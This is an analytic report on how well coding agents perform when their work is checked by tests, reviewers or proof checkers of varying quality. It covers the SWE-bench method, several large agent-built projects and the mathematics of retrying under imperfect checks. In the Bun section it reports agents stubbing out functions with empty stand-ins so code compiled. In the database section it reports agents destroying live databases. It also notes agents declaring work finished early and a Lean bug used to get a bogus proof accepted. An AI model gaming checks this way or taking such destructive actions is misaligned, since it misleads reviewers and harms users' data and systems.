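# How reliable autonomous coding agents are when checking their work is slow, ambiguous or costly

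## Coding agents, checks and retries

A coding agent is a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to write more of it) running in a loop with tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and submit changes to software. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how widely people use such agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, gives nearly the same definition. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. A user types a request in ordinary English, and the agent works for minutes or sometimes days, then returns the changed code.

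How far people can rely on code written by agents depends heavily on how easily they can tell good work from bad. Agents can do very large jobs when a program can check every attempt immediately and a failure wastes only computing time. Much software work lacks these conditions. The request may be vague, a fault may not surface for months, and the only useful check may be review by a busy person.

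### How an agent handles one request

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes an agent asked to fix failing tests. A test suite is a collection of small programs, each of which runs one piece of the software and compares the result with the expected one. The agent runs the suite to see what fails, reads the error messages, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits them, and runs the suite again. If a test still fails, the agent repeats these steps.

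A model only produces text, so the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions, carries out these actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to run a tool, such as one that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

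One user request can take hundreds of these rounds, and each round makes the prompt longer. Longer prompts cost more because people pay for models by the token (a unit of text, often a short word or part of one). A model can also process only a limited number of tokens at a time, so the harness replaces the history with a summary when the prompt nears that limit. Anthropic warns that this can lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

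*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a teaching agent whose whole loop takes 18 lines of code. It has five tools: list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, and finish. Using one of OpenAI's smaller models, Ark solved 8 of 10 maintenance tasks. The loop ends when the model picks "finish" and supplies a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and lines to add. Ark validates the patch, but the model decides whether to run the tests, with written instructions to run them when the task concerns the program's behaviour. An agent with this design can therefore report success without having run the tests.

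Commercial harnesses are far bigger. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses and divided each into the same seven parts: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, permissions, coordination of helper agents, and extensions. The smallest has about 100 lines of code. Its makers report bug-fixing scores in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, though the scores come from different models and dates. The extra code mostly provides safety, error recovery and cost control.

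After the agent finishes, someone usually decides whether to accept its change. Most projects keep their code under version control, typically with git, a program that records every change so that anyone can go back to an earlier version. A contributor, human or agent, proposes a change by opening a pull request, so that others can review it before it becomes part of the project. A maintainer, who has the authority to merge changes into the project, can accept the pull request, ask for revisions or close it.

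### Supervised and fully agentic work

In supervised use, a person intervenes repeatedly as the agent works. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of adding a like button to a website. The agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the result, then the user reviews it and writes the next prompt. People can also supervise individual actions. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes permissions that let a user set each tool as always allowed, allowed only after asking, or forbidden. Recent versions of Claude Code start in a mode where a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and risky) reviews most actions in the background instead of asking the user. A supervised session can now run for a long time without anyone approving anything, although the user can still interrupt.

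A workflow is fully agentic when no person steers or checks the agent between the request and the delivered change. Carlini's project at Anthropic in early 2026, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, came close to this. For two weeks, 16 agents worked on a shared code base with permission prompts switched off, and a short script started a new Claude Code session whenever the last one ended. Carlini still steered the agents indirectly by adding tests as new kinds of mistake turned up.

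A maintainer may still review the code after a fully agentic run, but they see only the finished change, so nobody has the chance to catch an early mistake while the agent is working.

### Five properties of a check

Coding agents owe much of their success to retrying many times after they fail. A check is anything that accepts or rejects an attempt, such as a test suite, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, a second model acting as reviewer, or a person. Retrying works best with a cheap perfect check, which costs almost nothing, returns a result immediately, and never accepts wrong work or rejects correct work. A task's check can easily have some of these properties and lack others.

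A check's accuracy is how often it gives the right verdict on what it examines. A test that fails one run in twenty because the network is slow is inaccurate, and so is a test that passes when the function under test returns nonsense. The second kind of error, passing work that is wrong, is a false acceptance.

Completeness concerns what a check examines. Every test in a suite can be correct even if none of them covers security or whether another programmer could follow the code. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a passing test "checks only selected behavior". Such gaps also lead to false acceptances, but they are harder to fix than incorrect tests because someone must first realize that a test is missing, and the person who requested the code may not have specified everything they wanted.

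The speed of a check predicts its cost less reliably than one might expect. An overnight test run on an otherwise idle machine is nearly free, while a senior engineer may answer in a minute, but that engineer's time is expensive.

Whether a failed attempt can be undone depends on where the agent acts and hardly at all on the check. Undoing changes to files takes almost no effort. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes that version control in the coding agent Aider makes each step "auditable and reversible".

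Others have listed similar conditions for training AI. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He gives verifiability five parts: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed. Wei doesn't list the ability to undo an attempt, probably because training usually happens in simulated settings that reset each time. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), does include it. He asks for an environment that is "resettable", efficient enough for many attempts, and able to score each attempt automatically. When an agent works on someone's real software, the ability to reset is often the first of these conditions to be lost.

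Four tasks show how differently the five properties can fall.

| Task | Accurate | Complete | Fast | Cheap | Can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler judged against a reference compiler | Very nearly | For correct output only | On samples | Yes | Yes |
| Bug fix with hidden tests | Mostly | Partly | For the grader | For the grader | Yes |
| New feature in a mature project | A matter of judgement | Depends on the reviewer | No | No | Easily, until the merge |
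| Change to a live database | Often | Rarely | Often | Often | Sometimes not at all |

### A compiler with a reference to match

A C compiler translates C programs into instructions a processor can run. GCC, a long-established free compiler, already does this well, so Carlini's agents could compare their results with a known-good answer, which most projects lack. The hardest target was the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Carlini's test program compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files compiled by the new compiler. If it broke, the program could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again to narrow down which file was causing the failure.

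This test of correctness was about as accurate as checks get, but it missed some pairs of files that worked separately and failed together. Finding those took another technique. Left alone, the agents would also spend hours running tests, so Carlini added an option to run a random 1% or 10% sample. Failed attempts used only computing time and could be discarded with git.

The example falls short on completeness. With every optimisation on, the new compiler produces less efficient code than GCC does with every optimisation off, and Carlini rates its source code well below what an expert would write. He had assigned separate agents to both problems. Someone who needed a fast compiler would call the project a failure, even though it passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

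### A bug fix with hidden tests

Hidden tests are grading tests that the agent cannot see. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) began the practice of using them to grade coding agents on real projects inside a sandbox, a sealed-off copy that the evaluator can reset.

SWE-bench draws its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. To qualify, a pull request had to be merged by the maintainers, resolve an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) and change the project's tests. Those tests were then run before and after the human fix, and the pull request was kept only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. For each one, the model gets the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the complete code as it stood just before the fix. It doesn't see the human solution or its tests.

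To grade an attempt, the evaluator resets the code to its earlier state, adds the hidden tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. The attempt succeeds only if every test on two lists passes. The fail-to-pass list holds tests that failed because of the issue. The pass-to-pass list, with a median of 51 tests per task, holds tests that already passed, and is used to catch regressions (changes that break working behaviour). A patch that does not apply scores zero. The code is reset with git before the next task.

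The best model of 2023 solved 1.96% of the tasks, a figure that is now out of date. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes successor benchmarks that extend the method to other programming languages, issues with screenshots, new features and longer jobs. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 tasks that human annotators had screened. It became the standard benchmark but has since lost that role.

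Hidden tests are fairly accurate. Brand and Denain (2025) estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. They counted one task as an error on a strict reading because the issue mentioned only a problem with negative hours, while the tests also checked negative minutes. Hidden tests are less complete than they are accurate, because grading runs only the tests in the files that the human fix touched. A patch can therefore break something elsewhere in the project and still count as a success, and Brand and Denain cite earlier work that found model-written patches doing this.

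The grader also gets its verdict quickly and cheaply, but the agent never sees that verdict and has to rely on the visible tests and any it writes itself. This seems to matter a great deal. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) distinguishes between tasks that an agent can easily check for itself, tasks that only a trainer or evaluator can readily check, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. Its author's impression is that performance drops most as soon as the agent can no longer check its own work.

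The same distinction underlies two common measures. Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators often repeat each task. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) ran seven models three times each on 300 tasks in five programming languages and reported both pass@1 and pass@3. The two measures can differ widely. If one model always solves the same half of the tasks and another has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass@3 is 50% for the first and about 88% for the second. A user benefits from those extra 38 points only if they can identify an attempt that worked. Benchmarks use hidden tests for this. In ordinary use, another check is needed, and how much retries help depends on how often that check is wrong.

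### A new feature in a mature project

Jimenez and colleagues left out every task whose tests call a function or class that first appears in the human solution. Such names are usually arbitrary and the issue rarely mentions them, so even a skilled programmer might have no way to pass the tests. Building a new feature consists largely of similar choices, such as what to name things, where to put the code and how to handle cases nobody mentioned.

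The project's existing tests are still useful here because they can show, quickly and with little compute, that the feature has broken something that used to work. They don't test the feature itself. An agent can write new tests for it, but those will be based on the agent's own reading of the request, including any misreading.

A maintainer therefore has to decide whether the feature fits the project and whether anyone wants to look after it for the next ten years. Two maintainers might well disagree, and the decision may take days and keep the maintainer from other work. A Redwood Research author reports that "taste", the ability to make good decisions when the right one isn't obvious, is often the main bottleneck when the specification is loose. Undoing the work is easy before the merge, because closing the pull request leaves the code as it was. It is harder after a release, because other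 people's programs may depend on the feature.

### A change to a live database

Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. In July, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database, one that a running service was using, after mistaking it for a test database, and backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The Russian headline quotes the agent's message, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame."

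In both cases, the agent's own messages made the failure plain, but detecting it accurately and with almost no effort did not bring the data back. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so users can undo bad edits, but Anthropic states that this protection cannot cover actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) keeps an agent's environment separate from its model and harness for a similar reason, since a short command that is harmless in a simulator can affect a live bank.

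The completeness of a check also matters for less drastic changes. After an agent restructures a table of orders, a query can confirm within seconds that all the rows are still there, but the team may not learn until the end of the month whether the monthly billing program can still read them.

The usual precaution is to test the change first on a copy of the data, where a failure can be undone. The copy may lack unusual records that have built up in the live data over the years, so a change that works on the copy may still fail on the live data. The test also protects the live data only if the agent is working on the copy, and in the July case the agent had confused the copy with the live data.

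## Large projects built against automatic checks

Agents can finish jobs that would take people months or years when the work is checked automatically and they can retry without penalty. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research offered an explanation for this, based partly on his own experiments.

### Greenblatt's class of easy-to-verify tasks

Greenblatt's explanation covers software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need little "ideation", his term for ideas not already on the internet. A well-specified command-line program usually qualifies. Software that coordinates many machines or depends on difficult algorithms fits less well because it is hard to build in small steps.

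An agent can first write a test suite or benchmarks, then spend a very long time improving its solution against them. This works if the tests are easy to write and run, and a failure makes it fairly clear what to fix. The agent still gets confused and makes bad decisions, but it usually corrects them in later rounds. The tests may also be wrong, so Greenblatt suggests having several agents write separate sets of tests, or having the agent keep improving its tests as it works.

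He argues that easy checking helps agents both during training and at work. AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Every attempt needs a score, so companies can train most heavily on tasks that a program can grade. Once trained, an agent can keep trying until its tests pass. If he is right, this helps explain why performance drops so much when an agent can't check its own work. On tasks that only a trainer can grade, the agent still benefits from training but can't use test results to correct its work.

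Greenblatt quantifies the effect with the 50% time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, at which a model succeeds half the time. He estimated that in March 2026 the horizon on his class of tasks was between a month and several years, about 20 times as long as on METR's own tasks. He had expected it to be four times as long. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, he thinks the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. These figures imply that the horizon is 40 to 60 times as long on the easiest tasks to check as on an AI company's everyday work. They are one researcher's rough estimates, and he thinks the horizon at 90% success is much shorter.

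Greenblatt also ran agents on two software projects of his own, each of which would need 3 to 30 person-years. The agents completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work. One program matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. Both had low-quality code. Greenblatt hasn't named the programs, so nobody else can check these judgements.

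The agents also did not work entirely on their own. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to build and how to measure progress. Later he had to remind the agents which measures mattered and tell them to clean up their code. He also had to push them to continue, because they tended to treat the work as finished before attempting any serious improvement. He expects 15 minutes of human advice a day would help a lot, since many of the mistakes were obvious even to someone who barely knew the project.

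Another of his experiments went poorly even though the results were easy to check. He asked the agents to improve a piece of AI research that people had already optimised well. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. They were bad at finding good ideas and at deciding which ones deserved more effort. An easy check lets an agent reject bad ideas quickly, but the agent still has to come up with good ones.

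### The C compiler

Carlini's compiler is one of the examples behind Greenblatt's argument, and its code is public. The 16 agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust code without internet access, in nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions that cost just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux 6.9 kernel for three processor families. It also compiles the database SQLite, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom.

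Carlini put most of his effort into the agents' environment, especially the tests. He collected existing compiler test suites and wrote scripts for building well-known free programs. He considers a nearly perfect check essential because the agents will otherwise solve the wrong problem. The tests printed only a few lines and saved the details to a file, since thousands of lines of output would have filled the model's working memory.

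At first, hundreds of separate tests were failing, and each agent could pick a different one. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, which stopped the others from taking it. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent moved on to a different free program and tried to get it to compile.

This arrangement stopped working with the Linux kernel, which is effectively one giant task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. They made progress again when Carlini used the comparison against GCC, which let each agent look for bugs in a different group of files.

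Besides the slow output and mediocre source code, Carlini lists several failures. PC processors start up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs there. The new compiler's output for this code is more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC instead. The project's own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a runnable program, were still unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's versions in his demonstration. The compiler also fails on some projects and cannot yet replace an ordinary one.

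Late in the project, new features began to break old ones. Carlini responded with stricter automatic tests on every change, but his attempts to remove the remaining limitations still often broke something else. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Claude Opus 4.6, the model he was using.

### Moving Bun to another language

The Bun migration shows what agents can do when a mature project already has a large test suite. Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator used agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. His account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), is detailed but not independent, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the work.

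Bun moved from Zig to Rust partly to get a better check. Zig leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had repeatedly caused crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes automatically, whereas the team would have had to rely on reviewers to enforce stricter rules.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Its tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against the Rust version. On one Linux system, they included about 60,000 tests with nearly 1.4 million comparisons. The team had built up these tests over years of ordinary work, so the agents only had to run them.

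Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* comments that the guide makes sense to an expert in Rust, which suggests how much expertise went into it. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448, with up to about 64 agents working at once. One agent wrote each file and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw the change but none of the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They found several memory errors in code that compiled cleanly.

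None of the translated code worked at first. Compiling it produced about 16,000 errors, which Sumner's workflow divided among the agents. Some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty function with an empty stand-in, which compiles without error. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the agents stopped doing this within hours.

The agents then worked through the test suite. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and 11 days after the start every test passed on all six platforms. Sumner checked by hand that the tests were running and had not been skipped, then merged the code. He spent most of those 11 days watching the agents' output, and when something went wrong, he usually changed their instructions instead of fixing the code himself. The job cost about $165,000, and he thinks it would have taken three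 engineers a year.

The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, all now fixed, and the test suite missed every one. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, assertions in Zig always run, but the Rust version used a kind that is removed from release builds. One of these assertions contained code that a feature needed, so the feature worked for Bun's developers but broke for some users. In another case, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the original number was 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects exceeded.

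Nineteen regressions is few for a program this size, but that counts only those found so far. The Rust version has since had heavy use, as Claude Code has run on it from June 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, confirmed that Claude Code uses the Rust version by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the installed program.

### Machine-checked mathematics

Of the automatic checks, a proof checker comes closest to being both fast and perfect. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs, and its core program, the kernel, verifies every step, whereas a test suite only samples a program's behaviour. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days, with occasional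 high-level instructions from one researcher. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been leading a human effort to prove the theorem in Lean, compiled the proof and ran a tool that confirms it proves the intended statement, as he reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026). The tool is needed because Lean would also accept a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. Checking still takes time, and this proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Lean's whole mathematics library. The check is also not quite perfect. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a bug in Lean to get a nonsensical proof of the same theorem accepted. The bug was outside the kernel, in an optional shortcut that runs compiled code. Lean lists any use of this shortcut among a proof's assumptions, and Anthropic's proof relies only on the three standard assumptions, so it does not use the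 shortcut.

### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes the coding tool of the same name, tried a larger project than the compiler with a much weaker check. In January 2026, hundreds of its agents spent nearly a week building a web browser from scratch. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that they wrote over a million lines of code and used trillions of tokens.

In Cursor's first design, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. Twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. The agents also avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then divided them into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out. After each cycle, a judge model decided whether to continue. Cursor had also tried an agent that handled quality control and resolved conflicts between changes,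 but Lin writes that it caused more bottlenecks than it solved. Lin doesn't mention a test suite that the browser had to pass.

Two days after Cursor announced the project, a critic tried to compile the public code and got 34 errors. The critic's post, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026), also reported that the project's automatic builds were failing, that Cursor had merged recent changes anyway, and that none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly. Cursor had never explicitly said that the browser worked, but the critic complained that the company's screenshots and talk of "meaningful progress" gave that impression.

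Cursor responded by updating the code and adding build instructions. Three days after the criticism, Willison followed the instructions on a Mac and got a working browser (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge stray plus sign. Willison was impressed, and took these glitches as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

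The two accounts don't conflict, since they describe different versions of the code. The agents had evidently produced a lot of usable work, because a few days were enough to get the browser running. But they had also kept going for at least 100 saved versions without a clean build. Compiling the code was a good check that they could have run at any time with a single command, but nothing forced them to pass it before adding more code. The judge's job was to decide whether the project should continue, which is a different question from whether the code works.

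Browsers have better checks than this, including public conformance suites that test whether a browser follows web standards. Willison calls these suites "the cheat code" for building a browser. In Cursor's own code, its agents spent over three weeks replacing Solid with React, a rival library for building user interfaces, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. The change passed the project's existing automatic tests, but Lin still said it needed careful review.

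### Do these projects succeed because they split easily?

A reply to Greenblatt's post proposed a different explanation for the agents' success, comparing them to an unlimited supply of programmers who each stay on the project for only a few days. If the job is to copy an existing program that comes with tests, a newcomer can pick one failing test, study how the original behaves, write the missing piece, and rerun the tests to check that nothing else broke. Enough newcomers could finish the whole program this way, but they would probably make many mistakes in areas the tests didn't cover and leave behind code that was hard to maintain. The compiler and Greenblatt's own projects have much the same faults.

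On this view, an agent team that does a year's work has done many jobs lasting a few days each. Its success would be weak evidence about how agents would handle work that one person has to hold in their head for months. Greenblatt broadly agreed, and thought the horizon, measured this way, was reasonably likely to be only a few days. But he said such agents could still be very useful, partly because they are already extremely good at picking up a project from written notes. He added that his estimates assumed a budget no larger than the cost of human workers, so they did not depend on unlimited labour.

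The Fermat project is the best evidence for this explanation. The agents had a nearly perfect check from the start, but their early attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which others to help agents choose what to prove next. *Prove2Me* (2026), by DAPLab, the Columbia University group that built the platform, adds that the earlier agents had duplicated each other's work. The platform also made compiling faster and helped agents find theorems they could reuse, so its record of dependencies may not fully explain the success.

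Carlini's project supports the same conclusion. His agents could easily tell whether the kernel compiled, but they made no progress until they could divide it up. The 16-bit startup code had an even simpler test, which was whether it fit into 32 kilobytes. There was no obvious way to divide that problem among the agents, and they never solved it. It may also have been too hard for the model.

Splitting up a job is not enough by itself. Cursor's planners divided the browser among hundreds of workers, with few conflicts by Lin's account, but the code didn't compile when the critic tried it. The model's ability also matters. Carlini had given the compiler project to earlier models, and the one just before Opus 4.6 built a compiler that could pass large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.

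The two explanations are hard to separate because the check itself often divides the work into separate jobs. Each of the 972 failing test files was a job, as was each of Bun's 16,000 compiler errors. Comparing the new compiler with GCC showed which files contained a fault, while compiling the whole kernel showed only that a fault existed. Both tests could be equally accurate, fast and cheap, yet the comparison let 16 agents work on different bugs, while the kernel build had them all fixing the same one. How precisely a check locates a fault therefore seems to matter about as much as how reliably it detects one.

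Without an automatic check, a maintainer's only comment might be that a new feature doesn't feel right. The agents then have no dependable way to test their next attempt and no list of faults to divide among themselves. The maintainer could break the work into smaller pieces for them, but would then have to review every piece and decide whether the pieces fit together.

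## What a retry is worth when the check makes mistakes

Carlini's agents could keep retrying because a faulty compiler almost never passed the comparison with GCC. Most checks are less accurate, so another attempt could produce a correct solution, but it could also produce a wrong one that the check accepts. A retry is also worth less if it is likely to fail for the same reason as the last attempt.

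### The arithmetic

Suppose each attempt at a task has a chance p of being right, regardless of earlier attempts. All k attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k, so an agent with a perfect check succeeds with probability 1−(1−p)^k. If p is 0.3, the agent's chance of success is 30% with one attempt and 94% with eight.

Now suppose the check accepts right work at rate a and wrong work at rate f, and the agent delivers the first attempt that passes. An attempt is right and accepted with probability pa, and wrong and accepted with probability (1−p)f. The share of accepted work that is right, which statisticians call precision, is therefore

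pa / (pa + (1−p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. A retry only replaces work that the check has rejected, so it cannot help once wrong work has passed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the chance of delivering right work within k attempts as the precision multiplied by 1−(1−s)^k, where s = pa + (1−p)f is the chance that the check accepts any one attempt. With more attempts, the chance of delivering right work rises towards the precision but never exceeds it.

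If an agent is right 80% of the time, and a check accepts 95% of its right work and 85% of its wrong work, then about 82% of the accepted work is right (a precision of 0.76/0.93). Accepting everything without a check would give 80%. The table compares this check with a perfect one and with one that accepts only 10% of wrong work.

| Attempts allowed | Perfect check | a = 0.95, f = 0.10 | a = 0.95, f = 0.85 |
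|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 96% | 93% | 81% |
| 3 | 99% | 96% | 82% |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 97% | 82% |

Rejecting right work does much less damage than accepting wrong work, because the agent usually only has to try again. If the check in the third column accepted only half of right work, its precision would still be 95%. Precision depends on the ratio of a to f, because acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is right by that ratio. The agent starts with odds of 4 to 1, so a ratio of 9.5 raises them to 38 to 1, while a ratio of 0.95/0.85 raises them to only about 4.5 to 1.

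With only one attempt, even a fairly good check lowers the success rate, as the first row shows. Iyengar found this on SWE-bench Verified, using a model that estimated how likely each patch was to be correct. The agent solved 32.5% of the tasks with no filter and 25.1% when it had to discard any patch rated below 50%, because the filter rejected some correct patches and the agent couldn't try again. A user might still prefer the filter, since no code is often better than broken code that looks finished.

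### Why the next attempt often fails too

These formulas assume that attempts succeed or fail independently, which isn't true in practice. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models chains of 20 successive coding requests, with eight attempts at each chain, and graded the results with hidden tests. A single attempt completed 51% of the chains on average. If every chain were equally hard and the attempts were independent, at least one of the eight would succeed 99.7% of the time. The measured rate (pass@8) was 71%.

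Differences in difficulty between chains can produce this gap. An agent that could never complete 29% of the chains, and completed each of the others on 72% of attempts, would have a pass@1 of 51% and a pass@8 of 71%. Retries would help it a lot on most chains and not at all on the rest.

Real tasks don't divide this neatly by difficulty, but the models tended to fail on the same chains. On 46 of the 280 chains, all ten models succeeded on the first attempt, and on another 44, all ten failed. If the models had failed independently, both groups would probably have been empty. When two models failed on the same chain, their first error was at the same request 45% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance.

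Some of this overlap could come from unfair requests in the benchmark, because every model would fail a request whose hidden tests check for something the request doesn't mention. In earlier trials, two models had failed to solve about a fifth of the requests. But within the chains, models passed those requests only 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points less often than the others, so unfair requests probably explain little of the overlap.

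Switching to another model helps somewhat. With eight attempts each, the ten models together completed all but 19 of the chains, or 93%. The best single model's pass@8 was 84%, but that took only eight attempts per chain instead of 80.

Software engineers ran into shared failures long before coding agents. They hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and taking the majority output. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programmers, who each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee's theoretical explanation was that people with similar training tend to misread the same unclear parts of a specification in the same way.

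*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. Of a million random inputs, 429 made two or more of the 48 programs tested fail, 3.7 times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. Many agents had made the same mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the agent did not remove the shared failures.

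Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 per million inputs to 131. However, more than half of the original average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two sound programs can outvote that one. Voting also requires answers that a computer can compare, such as a yes-or-no launch decision. Two good designs for a new feature may have too little in common to be compared this way.

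### When retrying makes things worse

If tests sometimes accept wrong code, there is a limit to how much a model can gain by retrying until its code passes, however much computing it uses. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), at a time when many researchers hoped that retrying would let a weak model match a strong one. If only 70% of the weak model's accepted solutions are right, it can never match a strong model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt. The models in the paper are long out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

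They also analyzed imperfect checks on tasks of uneven difficulty. In one example, based on a small model solving short programming puzzles, 58% of tasks are easy and the model solves them 87% of the time. It solves the remaining, hard tasks 13% of the time. The check accepts all correct solutions and a quarter of wrong ones.

With these numbers, 84% of the solutions accepted on the first attempt are right. But a rejection suggests that the task is hard. After one rejection, the chance of a hard task rises from 42% to 83%, so only 58% of the solutions accepted on the second attempt are right. On the third attempt, 42% are right. The precision formula gives a fixed ceiling for any one task, but across a mixture of tasks, solutions accepted on later attempts are less likely to be right.

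If a false acceptance does as much harm as a right solution does good, the agent in this example should give up after two attempts, even if computing is free. Stroebl and colleagues then tested real models on the puzzles. When they assumed that a false acceptance does four times as much harm as a right solution does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. If the harm is great enough, it is best not to make any attempts.

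The false acceptance rate also depends on which model wrote the code. Iyengar compared 17 older models on the same puzzles and found that the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions from one of the weakest and 31% of those from GPT-4o, the strongest. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are more likely to pass the tests. A team therefore needs to remeasure its false acceptance rate when it changes models.

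### Agents as reviewers

When a project lacks good tests, a second model can review the work instead. Cuadron and Gupta asked each of their ten models to review 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written each one. Half were wrong, and each wrong one was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests, but their verdicts were right only 53% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

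Seven of the models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the right ones. They also accepted 40% to 55% of the wrong ones, so their strictness helped very little.

By the precision formula, work these reviewers approve is only slightly more likely to be right than unreviewed work. Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, accepted 92% of right work and 77% of wrong work. If 80% of the work it receives is right, 83% of the work it approves is right. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure is just over 80%, and it would reject 58% of the right work.

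These mistakes were probably harder to catch than most, because the model that made each one had already missed it, almost always after running tests. Some of the implementations counted as wrong may also have been reasonable. In a first pass at sorting the benchmark's failures by cause, a model labelled a third of them as suspected cases of faulty or overly strict hidden tests. Even so, a reviewing agent in ordinary use also has to check work that was submitted as finished, and the original request may be unclear there too.

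Reviewers were also more lenient with their own work, though nobody had told them it was theirs. The three strict models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of those written by other models. A model that misreads a request while writing the code will probably misread it again while reviewing.

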